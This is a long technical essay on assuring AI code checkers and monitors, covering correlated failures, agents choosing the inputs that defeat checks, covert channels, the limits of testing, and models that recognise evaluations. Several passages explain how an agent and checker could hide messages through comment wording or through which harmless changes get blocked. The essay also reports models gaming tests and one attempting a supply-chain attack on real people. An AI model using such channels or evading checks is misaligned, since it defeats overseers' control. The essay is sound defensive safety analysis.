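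Testing gives surprisingly little support to a claim of perfection. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, even endless successful tests need not raise confidence that a program is perfect. A program with a tiny failure rate would pass them too. They propose claiming only that B is quasi-perfect, with a failure rate of at most some small number $\varepsilon$. If $p_B$ is now the probability that B misses even this standard, the bound becomes

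$$\varepsilon(1-p_B)+p_A\,p_B.$$

For a reactor with two expected demands a year for 50 years, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. That is practically as good as never failing, as long as the demands arise by accident.

### False alarms

A system that stops whenever either of its two parts objects will stop for every false alarm from either part. If each of two checkers blocks 1% of the company's 9,900 harmless changes a month, together they block between 99 and 198. The total is 99 if they raise all the same false alarms and 198 if they share none, so overlapping mistakes are helpful here.

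False alarms can be dangerous as well as expensive. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, and responded by resetting part of the electronics. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, because it had stalled. The reset blanked the instrument displays while the pilots were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified. Its designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect.

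Trying to prevent false alarms can also connect two systems that were supposed to be separate. In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. One main computer could no longer send commands to the pumps but still counted as healthy, so the crew got no warning from the device. The company would make the same mistake if it let its learned checker overrule a simple rule that blocked too many changes.

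### Which overseers could be perfect

The company's learned checker can't serve as B. It passed four of the 1,000 harmful changes in its test, and even one failure is enough to show that it is imperfect, so its $p_B$ is 1. Littlewood and Rushby would have engineers replace such a component entirely, because repairing the one fault they found gives little assurance about the others. A large learned monitor with no observed failures is hardly a better candidate. It has billions of parameters and no exact specification, so engineers have no basis for arguing that it would never fail.

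A simple access limit is a much better candidate. The company could give the agent an account without permission to change the login code, or install a short program that rejects any change to a fixed list of files. Engineers could read such a program in an afternoon and prove what it does. They would also have to account for everything the limit depends on, including the operating system and whoever can grant permissions.

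But a simple rule covers much less than "harm". If B protects only the login code, the product $p_A \times p_B$ applies only to harmful changes to that code. For a back door anywhere else, the company has only the learned checker, so there is no second failure rate to multiply by. The company can write more rules, but a rule that forbids everything dangerous would probably also stop the agent from doing its job.

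### How often language models share mistakes

For the rest of the product, the company might still want two learned checkers. Many AI safety plans similarly use defence in depth, in which several imperfect protections each catch some of what the others miss. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, and stresses that extra techniques would add nothing if all of them failed in the same conditions. Researchers have begun to measure how much the failures of language models overlap.

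*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The rate was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where guessing would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where guessing would give 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

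Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. This correlation doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. But a judge that shares an agent's misconception has no basis for marking it wrong, so a company that picks the most capable agent and the most capable judge may be picking two with the same misconceptions.

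The company needs to know how often two checkers are both wrong about the same change, which is not quite the same as how often models choose the same wrong answer. A checker only passes or blocks a change, so two checkers that are both wrong about it always give the same wrong answer.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine models from seven families. The judges answered 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the two contradict each other. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

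$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx2.2.$$

When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. But the "correct" answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions.

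Buying from different vendors gives limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models, using each model's internal activations to read whether it judged claims true or false. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models made so many errors that about half of the shared ones would have occurred even if their errors were independent.

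The company's two checkers each have a miss rate of 0.001. If their errors had a correlation of 0.26, both would miss the same problem about once in 3,800 cases, compared with once in a million if their errors were independent. Nearly all of these joint misses would be due to the correlation. Even so, a single checker would miss almost four times as often as the pair. The exact figure is unreliable because the correlation comes from models that were wrong far more often, and it may be different for rare mistakes.

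*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often all the models in a group fail at once, since no method of voting or choosing among answers can succeed then. On open-ended mathematics and coding, the correlations between pairs of models understated this rate by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3. A company that tested a panel of three or more checkers only in pairs, and calculated from those results how often they all fail together, would therefore underestimate the rate.

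A person might make a more independent second check than another model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. However, the company would need the correlation between a person's errors and a model's, which neither figure measures.

### When the agent chooses the demand

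All these probabilities describe cases drawn at random. That is reasonable for a reactor, which doesn't search for the accident that its protection system handles worst. An agent that wants to get a back door into the product may do exactly that. If it can find one kind of change that A always misses, A fails with probability 1, and the measured $p_A$ is irrelevant. Only part of the earlier argument survives:

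$$\Pr[\text{A and B both fail}]\le\Pr[\text{B is imperfect}]=p_B.$$

With the earlier numbers, the bound weakens from one in 100,000 to one in 100, but it holds whatever the agent submits and however often it tries, provided the agent did not help build B and can't alter it. Two learned checkers, each with a measured miss rate of 0.001, give the company no bound, because the agent can keep resubmitting one change that fools both.

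Using components with different flaws gives little protection against a search for an input that defeats them all. The two Lean kernels that accepted the false Collatz disproof had unrelated bugs, and a single proof exploited both. Quasi-perfection fails for a similar reason. A backup that fails on one demand in 10,000 is good enough for a reactor that will make 100 demands in its life, but an agent that knows which demand causes the failure can submit it on the first day.

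There are two ways to justify multiplying the failure rates. One is a worst-case guarantee for A. If A misses at most a share $q$ of harmful changes under every strategy open to the agent, both checkers fail with probability at most $q \times p_B$. This holds even if the agent knows B's flaw, because $q$ already covers the strategies that exploit it. Such guarantees are very hard to obtain for learned models (see the previous section).

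The other is for the company to supply the randomness itself. It could draw 5% of all changes at random after the agent has submitted them and have experts review those, so the agent can't control which changes the experts see. Each harmful change then has a 95% chance of escaping review. Because the draws are independent by design, the probability that 100 harmful changes all escape is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. This protects the company against a long campaign much better than against a single back door. It also assumes that the experts recognise any harmful change they review.

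### Safety assessments built on correlated research

The cases a checker sees can be skewed toward ones it misses, even when nobody intends to deceive it. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe. Developers train these agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that human reviewers don't notice. A reviewer's miss rate on ordinary mistakes would then be lower than their miss rate on the agents' mistakes.

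Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also argue that an assessment can be badly wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. The papers look convincing if they are treated as independent evidence, but they might all assume the same theory of how agents behave.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose an assessor starts at even odds, and each paper's results are twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would then reduce the probability of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. Now suppose that, even after reading them, the assessor sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong and the papers are uninformative. The probability of scheming is then

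$$0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.001\approx0.05,$$

about fifty times as high. The shared theory has the same role here as the common cause $C$ at Sizewell B, and another hundred papers based on it would make almost no difference.

Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI agents, because copies of one model share their weights and training data and can produce far more papers than people can compare. The measurements of shared errors make this prediction plausible. They add that a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them are correlated, and that the pattern can change suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out fails at the same time.

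An assessor could reduce the problem by relying on fewer papers, because people can trace the connections among five experiments far more easily than among five hundred. But if an agent selects the five, the assessment depends on that agent's judgment about which experiments matter.

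## Effects that a component's stated outputs do not show

A checker that never gives a wrong verdict could still harm the company by leaking a secret key. To judge changes to the login code, the checker may have to read files that contain the key. Its verdicts and comments could then reveal the key to the agent, which must not learn it.

The company could require that no comment contain the key, but a checker can satisfy this requirement and still reveal the key one bit at a time. For example, when the agent submits a change without tests, the checker could word its comment differently depending on one bit of the key.

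| Secret bit | Change submitted | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tests | "Blocked because tests are missing" |
| 1 | No tests | "Blocked because there are no tests" |

Both comments are accurate, and someone who read either one alone would find nothing wrong with it, but an agent that knows the pattern learns the bit.

### Requirements on one run and on many

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) distinguishes trace properties from hyperproperties. A trace property is a requirement that each run meets or fails by itself, such as never writing to the network after reading a file. A hyperproperty is a requirement on the whole set of runs that a system could produce. Formally, a trace property $P$ is a set of acceptable runs, and a hyperproperty $H$ is a set of acceptable sets of runs. A component whose set of runs is $M$ satisfies $P$ when $M \subseteq P$ and satisfies $H$ when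 $M \in H$.

The best-known hyperproperty is noninterference, which means that secrets have no effect on what outsiders see. Incer, Benveniste and colleagues (2021), in *Hypercontracts*, write one version as

$$\forall \sigma,\sigma' \in M:\quad L_0(\sigma)=L_0(\sigma')\ \Rightarrow\ L_f(\sigma)=L_f(\sigma'),$$

where $L_0(\sigma)$ is what an outsider can see at the start of run $\sigma$ and $L_f(\sigma)$ is what they can see at the end. The two runs in the table start with the same change and end with different comments, so together they violate the formula. Neither run violates it alone.

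An auditor may never find such a pair in the company's logs. The real key has only one value, so every logged run comes from the same row of the table. Somebody has to run the checker again with a different key to find the other row.

A limit on an average is also a hyperproperty. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a limit on mean response time over all runs. One slow response doesn't show that this limit has been broken, just as one missed change doesn't show that a checker's average miss rate is above 1%.

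### How a correct replacement can reveal a secret

Refinement lets the company replace a checker without changing its safety argument, as long as the argument depends only on trace properties. Clarkson and Schneider show how secrecy can be lost through refinement, using the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit.

| Secret bit | Outputs the specification allows | Output of one implementation |
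|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The specification satisfies the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. The implementation always outputs the secret, but it is a valid refinement because the specification allows each of the implementation's runs.

Planning for the most permissive component that satisfies a contract is enough for ordinary contracts, but not always for secrecy. The most permissive component here may output either bit whatever the secret is, and a component that uses less of that freedom can leak the secret. A checker has the same kind of freedom if its contract doesn't mention the wording of comments. The company could therefore start leaking its key after installing a new checker with a lower miss rate, even if it verified that the new checker's contract refines the old one.

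The policy in this example is also weak. If the system chose among its three options with equal probability, both outputs would always be possible, but the output would match the secret two-thirds of the time.

The problem also affects practical software designs. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) examines a published design for a stack, a data store that returns the most recently added item first, which several threads can use at once. The design correctly refines a simple stack in which every operation happens in a single instant. In a small program that uses the simple stack, no way of scheduling the threads can guarantee that a public variable ends up equal to a secret one, but some way of scheduling them can if the published design replaces the simple stack.

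One remedy is to choose requirements that refinement can't break. Clarkson and Schneider prove that these are exactly the requirements that a component still meets after losing some of its possible runs. The noninterference formula above is one of them. The specification in the table fails it even before refinement, because runs that look the same at the start can end in 0 or 1. The company could meet this requirement by fixing the exact comment for each kind of fault, but then it would have to settle every visible detail in advance.

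Preserving all hyperproperties at once is harder still. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) studies compilers that must preserve every hyperproperty of a program, even when attackers supply the code around it, and finds that the compiled program must have exactly the same set of runs as the original. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* instead treats a specification as a set of acceptable programs, which each design step narrows. If the set contains no leaky program at the start, no later step can introduce one.

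### Hypercontracts

Incer and colleagues use a similar idea to extend assume-guarantee contracts. A hypercontract is a pair $(\mathcal E, \mathcal S)$, in which $\mathcal E$ is a set of possible surroundings and $\mathcal S$ is a set of acceptable whole systems. A component $M$ satisfies it if

$$M \parallel E \in \mathcal S \quad\text{for every } E \in \mathcal E,$$

where $M \parallel E$ is the component joined to its surroundings. A replacement hypercontract must accept at least the same surroundings, and every component that satisfies it must also satisfy the old one. Secrecy therefore survives replacement, since the old hypercontract already excludes the leaky components.

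Composition and the quotient still work. In one example, a system must compute an output from a public input without revealing a secret number. One existing part computes the right function of the public input when the secret is 0, and another does so when the secret isn't 0. For other secrets, each part may do anything, including output the secret. The quotient gives the contract for the missing part, and a switch satisfies it by passing on the output of whichever part is reliable for the current secret. The switch reads the secret, but the final output is the same function of the public input in both cases. A rule that no part may read the secret would have excluded this design.

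Hypercontracts are harder to check than ordinary contracts. An engineer can check noninterference by running two copies of a component side by side with the same public input and different secrets, and verifying that their visible outputs match. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this method extends, using $k$ copies, to any requirement that $k$ runs are enough to refute. But a component with 1,000 states has up to a million joint states when paired with a copy of itself. Clarkson and Schneider had no complete method for requirements that no fixed number of runs can always refute.

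Contracts can also become very large. For requirements that refinement can't break, Incer and colleagues describe a hypercontract by listing its largest acceptable components. If two lists have $k$ and $k'$ entries, composition can produce $kk'$ entries and the quotient up to $k^{k'}$. With ten entries each, that is 100 and 10 billion. Noninterference for a part with an eight-bit public input and a one-bit output needs $2^{256}$ entries, one for each possible function. Engineers therefore need a compact language. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes HyperLTL, a logic that can express statements about every pair of runs but can't express many hyperproperties.

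Even in a small example, people can misjudge whether a component leaks a secret. Incer and colleagues introduce noninterference with a component that has two runs. In one run the secret, the public input and the output are all 0, and in the other they are all 1. They conclude that the component leaks the secret, but it satisfies their own formula for noninterference because the two runs start with different public inputs. An outsider can work out the secret, but could do so from the public input alone.

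### Spectre

Processors had this problem on a very large scale. An instruction set, the interface between a processor and its programs, specifies what each instruction does to the computer's memory and registers, but generally not how long the instruction takes.

To save time, modern processors guess which way a program will branch and start on the next instructions early. If a guess is wrong, the processor undoes the results, but it doesn't fully undo changes to its cache, a small store of recently used data. Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues (2020), in *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation*, illustrate the danger with a program that checks whether a position lies inside table A, reads the value there, and uses that value to choose a place in table B. An attacker can supply a position beyond the end of table A, where there is a secret:

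1. The processor guesses that the check will succeed, and reads the secret.
2. It reads the place in table B that corresponds to the secret, which brings that place into the cache.
3. The check fails, and the processor discards both values.
4. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each place in table B. The fast one reveals the secret.

*Spectre Attacks* (2018) reported that Intel, AMD and ARM processors in billions of devices were vulnerable. These processors were nonetheless following their instruction sets. In *Spectre is here to stay*, Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019) explain that many internal states of a processor correspond to one official state, and a program that can measure time can sometimes tell those internal states apart. A proof that the processor computes the right results doesn't rule this out. The Google team called the vulnerabilities design flaws rather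 than bugs, and noted that experts had overlooked them for decades. They knew of no complete fix in software, so they changed Chrome to rely on separate processes, which keep untrusted code out of the memory that holds other sites' secrets.

Guarnieri and colleagues proposed a contract that includes leaks. It lists what a program may reveal as it runs, such as the memory addresses it uses. Let $O_p(\sigma)$ be that list for program $p$ started in state $\sigma$, and let $V_p(\sigma)$ be what an attacker can actually see inside the processor. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states,

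$$O_p(\sigma)=O_p(\sigma')\ \Rightarrow\ V_p(\sigma)=V_p(\sigma').$$

This is a hyperproperty because it compares two runs. It also divides the work between hardware and software, since programmers must keep secrets out of everything on the list.

| What the contract lists | Processors that satisfy it in the team's model |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Only an ideal processor with no leaks |
| Branches and memory addresses on the correct path | A simple processor that doesn't guess |
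| The same, including on wrongly guessed paths | Modern processors that guess |

The team found that the hardware defences they studied protect a browser from a malicious web page, as long as the browser makes the usual bounds checks. Cryptographic code, which handles secrets itself, still needs extra protection.

Reineke (2026) argues in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* that leakage contracts let programmers prove their code resists leaks without studying the processor's internals. But a contract protects only against the observations its writers anticipated. The attacker modeled by Guarnieri and colleagues can observe caches, branch predictors and part of the queue of pending instructions. Mcilroy and colleagues cite other attacks that used power consumption, microphones and a phone's light sensor.

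Researchers are still finding leaks of this kind. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers found all the major Spectre variants on commercial RISC-V processors and read protected memory from one processor at 338 bytes a second. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes another attack, disclosed in September. Claude's proofs that 123 software libraries don't crash on RISC-V would remain true on a processor with these leaks, because the proofs don't cover what a program reveals.

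### An honest debater with another purpose

In AI oversight, too, an exchange can reach a correct result and still convey other things. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and a debater can prove it with true evidence. But the debater can choose evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance, which nobody asked the judge to decide.

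In their model, a debater maximises

$$\Phi+\lambda\Psi,$$

where $\Phi$ is success at the official task, $\Psi$ is success at some hidden objective, and $\lambda$ is how much the hidden objective matters to it. A debater has room to pursue $\Psi$ whenever several strategies do almost equally well at the task.

Correct answers can carry a message. For example, a program might have to return any one of $4m$ marked entries in a list, where a hidden bit determines whether a quarter or three quarters of the marked entries are in the second half. If the program picks a marked entry at random, its answer is always correct, but someone who guesses the bit from which half the entry is in will be right 75% of the time. After 11 searches, a guess based on the majority would be right about 97% of the time. A program that chose entries deliberately could use them to send a message of its own.

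Holland and colleagues then analyse an existing debate protocol. Debater A claims that a long computation, some of whose steps may require human judgment, would probably output yes. At each step, A reports the probability that the next bit is 1, and both debaters supply random numbers, which are used to sample the bit with that probability. Debater B can dispute any report. The judge then samples that one step and rules for whoever was right. If B never objects, the final bit is the verdict.

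Suppose A estimates each probability honestly and then shifts it up by $\Delta$ if a hidden bit is 1, or down by $\Delta$ if it is 0. The protocol has to tolerate small errors, because both debaters estimate by sampling. Its tolerance depends on a number $d$, which is at least 150 and is larger when the final answer is more sensitive to errors. Holland and colleagues prove that if $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$ and B is honest, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the computation's true probability of answering yes. Meanwhile, the information about the hidden bit in a transcript of $T$ steps grows at least in proportion to

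$$\min\{1,\Delta^2T\}.$$

Accurate reports and a correct verdict therefore don't prevent A from sending a hidden signal. But the proven leak is slow. Since $d$ is at least 150, $\Delta$ must be below 1/2,400, and $\Delta^2T$ reaches 1 only after more than 5.7 million steps. Over 1,000 steps, the proven leak is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. This is a lower bound, so the real leak could be larger. An AI agent's computation could also have millions of steps.

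The result is also weak evidence about harm, because it counts all the information available to the judge, even what the judge never notices, and does not distinguish a useful hint about neglected maintenance from an attempt at manipulation. It is a theorem about one protocol, with no experiments on language models. Still, it shows that a safety case establishing honest debate would need a separate argument about what else the transcript conveys.

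Holland and colleagues suggest letting B object when A's reports drift in one direction over a window of $W$ steps. This catches a constant shift of at least $1/(d\sqrt W)$, so a window of 256 steps catches a shift of $1/(16d)$. With the new rule, an honest A with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an A that makes such a shift wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has to sample every step in the window when B objects. The rule doesn't cover signals that average out over the window, and Holland and colleagues don't claim that it makes the transcript confidential.

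### Hidden signals between an agent and its checker

The company's agent and checker could also signal to each other, especially if they are copies of one model. The agent might write a change in a style that the checker recognises and treats leniently. To rule this out, the checker must give the same verdict to any two changes that do the same thing, whatever their style. This requirement is a hyperproperty. A single lenient verdict can't show a violation, because it may be an ordinary mistake.

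A guarantee that allows some errors leaves room for such signals. Suppose the contract lets the checker wrongly block 1% of the company's 9,900 harmless changes a month. The checker can stay within that limit and still choose which 99 to block. That choice can carry nearly 800 bits, enough to send a 256-bit key three times. The agent can read the message because it knows which of its changes were harmless.

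Testing the agent and the checker separately might not reveal this, since a signal needs both a sender and a receiver. The company can get better protection by limiting what they know and what they can choose:

- It can keep the key away from the checker, much as Chrome's designers moved secrets out of reach. A checker can't reveal a key that it has no way to learn.
- It can replace free-form comments with a short fixed list, although honest agents would then get less help in fixing their mistakes.
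- It can have a simple program remove comments and standardise the formatting before the checker sees a change. This leaves less room for signals in style, but the checker also loses explanations that might help it to spot a harmful change.
- Where several answers are equally good, such as which of ten bugs to report first, it can draw one at random.

None of these measures closes the channel completely, because the checker has to read the code and the agent has to learn whether its change passed. The company also needs new evidence about signalling whenever it replaces either model, even if the new model's ordinary contract refines the old model's.

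## What can be learned about a component from outside

Evidence that a large learned model meets its guarantee usually comes from black-box access, which means sending inputs to the component and observing its outputs without looking inside. The company can submit any change to its checker and record the verdict. It then has to decide from those records alone whether the checker satisfies its contract.

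### What a run of successes supports

Suppose the company draws $n$ harmful changes at random from the kinds its agent submits, and the checker catches all of them. If the checker's true miss rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the company can rule out every $p$ that would make the result less than 5% likely. The limit is where

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

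The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. If the checker catches all 10,000 harmful changes in a test, its miss rate is below about 0.0003 with 95% confidence. At 100 harmful changes a month, it would then miss at most one every 33 months on average. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If the checker misses one change in the test, the 3 becomes 4.7 at 95% confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a run of successes is likely to last. For a tester who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has worked for a time $t_0$ without failing will work for a further time $t$ with probability

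$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. By the same rule, a checker that has caught 10,000 harmful changes in a row has about a 1% chance of missing at least one of the next 100, and a 50% chance of missing at least one of the next 10,000.

A tester with good reasons to expect a reliable component gets better reliability figures, but most of the improvement comes from that prior belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in the million-hour figure before the test begins.

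### Very low failure rates

Safety-critical systems often have to do much better than 0.0003. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) considers a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion probability of failing on a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. To see one failure, engineers would have to run a single copy for 1.1 million years or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

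Fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the trend is unlikely to shorten this enough to be practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

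Such trends are slow because common faults appear first, leaving the rare ones. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, almost twelve times as much testing raised the average time to failure less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a fresh run of successes after each fix. The company has even more reason to start again after retraining its checker, because retraining could change any of its verdicts.

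A vendor's good record helps less than people might expect. If $n$ earlier checkers from the same vendor all met their targets, and the company had no prior opinion of the vendor, the next one will meet its target with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve. The formula also assumes that the new checker is the same kind as the earlier ones.

Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that seldom have to act and that engineers can test quickly. If testing each input takes a tenth of a second, their million-year test takes only 1.3 years for a system that receives one input a day, and 16 days for a system that receives one a month.

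The company's checker may be such a system. Suppose it is given 100 harmful changes a month, and the company wants at most a 1% chance that it misses any of them in ten years. Its miss rate has to be below about 0.0000008, and showing that takes about 3.6 million tests with no misses. At a minute per test, 1,000 copies could finish in two and a half days.

The difficulty is finding 3.6 million suitable harmful changes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt now is whether the test equipment can be trusted and whether answers are judged correctly. The company would probably have to ask an AI to write the changes. If that AI wrote 3,600 versions of each of 1,000 basic tricks, and the checker treated all versions of a trick alike, the company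 would effectively have only 1,000 tests, which would support a miss rate of 0.003, almost 4,000 times the target.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that they never set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though people cite them for one. The lowest failure rate engineers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and how much they can spend. Littlewood and Strigini are equally critical of certification schemes that replace measurement with a list of good development practices, because there is little hard evidence of how much those practices help.

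### Whether the tests resemble use

The bound of $3/n$ applies only to cases drawn from the same mix as the tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knows how to convert one site's reliability figure into the other's.

Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the test mix and the real mix give to any set of harmful changes. Then, at 95% confidence,

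$$\text{miss rate in use}\le\frac{3}{n}+\delta.$$

More testing reduces only the first term. The second, $\delta$, depends on how easily anyone could tell the tests from real work. Given a harmful change that is equally likely to come from a test or from real work, the best possible guesser is right about which with probability at most $(1+\delta)/2$. If that guesser is right 51% of the time, $\delta$ is 0.02. The bound after 10,000 successful tests is then 0.0203, about 68 times the 0.0003 that the company would have calculated.

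This is a worst case, in which the checker fails on everything that distinguishes real work from tests. For most software that is far too pessimistic, since an ordinary program's behaviour doesn't depend on whether someone is testing it. But a language model that can recognise tests may behave differently when it is tested.

### Models that recognise tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. From this work, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

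That figure doesn't measure $\delta$. If a model flags 96% of evaluations and 96% of real jobs as possible tests, those flags can't help it tell the two apart. To judge how far to trust a test result, the company would also need to know how often the model flags ordinary use. Even when a model correctly recognises a test, its behaviour may not change.

Anthropic's audit of the model came closer to measuring a change. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

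peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured an effect directly. The experiment used a programming environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the prompt gained one line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made hardly any difference, with 57% before and 53% after. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, and telling a model that it is in a test isn't the same as the model noticing.

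A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software a target depends on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so the belief may have been partly an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

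### What this does to a measured detection rate

A company that measures its checker's detection rate can go wrong through the checker, the agent or the people who label the results.

If the checker is a model that recognises tests, it may examine test changes more carefully than real ones. If it is also misaligned, it may catch every harmful change during the test and afterwards let through those it favours. The company can reduce this difference by inserting harmful edits into changes from its own past work and sending them through the normal queue among real submissions. Similarly, *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, summarises a finding that replaying conversations from real use measures agents' misbehaviour more accurately. The planted edits still have to look like what the agent would write, or the checker may learn to recognise them too.

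If the agent recognises tests, the harmful changes the company collects from them may not be representative. An agent that responded as Fable 5.2 did would take about a fifth as many shortcuts in recognisable tests as elsewhere. The detection rate measured on those shortcuts is still correct if they are as hard to catch as the ones the agent held back, but they may be the careless ones, which are easier to catch. An agent that thinks nothing real is at stake may also attack openly, and a checker that catches open attacks will look better than it is.

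The labels can also be biased. AISI used an AI monitor to look for cheating in its security tests, and estimated the monitor's miss rate from cheats that people had already found by hand. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* acknowledges that the monitor may miss other cheats, so AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Suppose there are 100 cheats, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and people find only the obvious ones. A monitor that catches 57 of the obvious cheats and 10 of the subtle ones has a measured miss rate of 5% and a true miss rate of 33%.

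A detection rate that is accurate for today's AI systems may not hold for future ones. In May 2026 AISI published a study, based partly on interviews with 25 experts, that identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concludes that current methods largely work well for today's systems but depend on properties that future systems may lack, such as reasoning in readable text and a limited ability to game tests. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), adds that the gaming of tests already threatens the validity of some audits.

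So the company's detection rate could fall even if the checker doesn't change. If the checker reads the agent's written reasoning, and next year's agent writes less of it, the old rate no longer applies. The contract should therefore state the assumptions that the agent's reasoning is readable and that the agent can't distinguish tests from use, and somebody should measure both whenever the agent changes. AISI warns that developers don't routinely track many of these properties, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

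### Backdoors that no test can find

Cryptographers have proved that black-box testing has limits that more tests cannot overcome. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A code checker that answers "pass" or "block" is a classifier.

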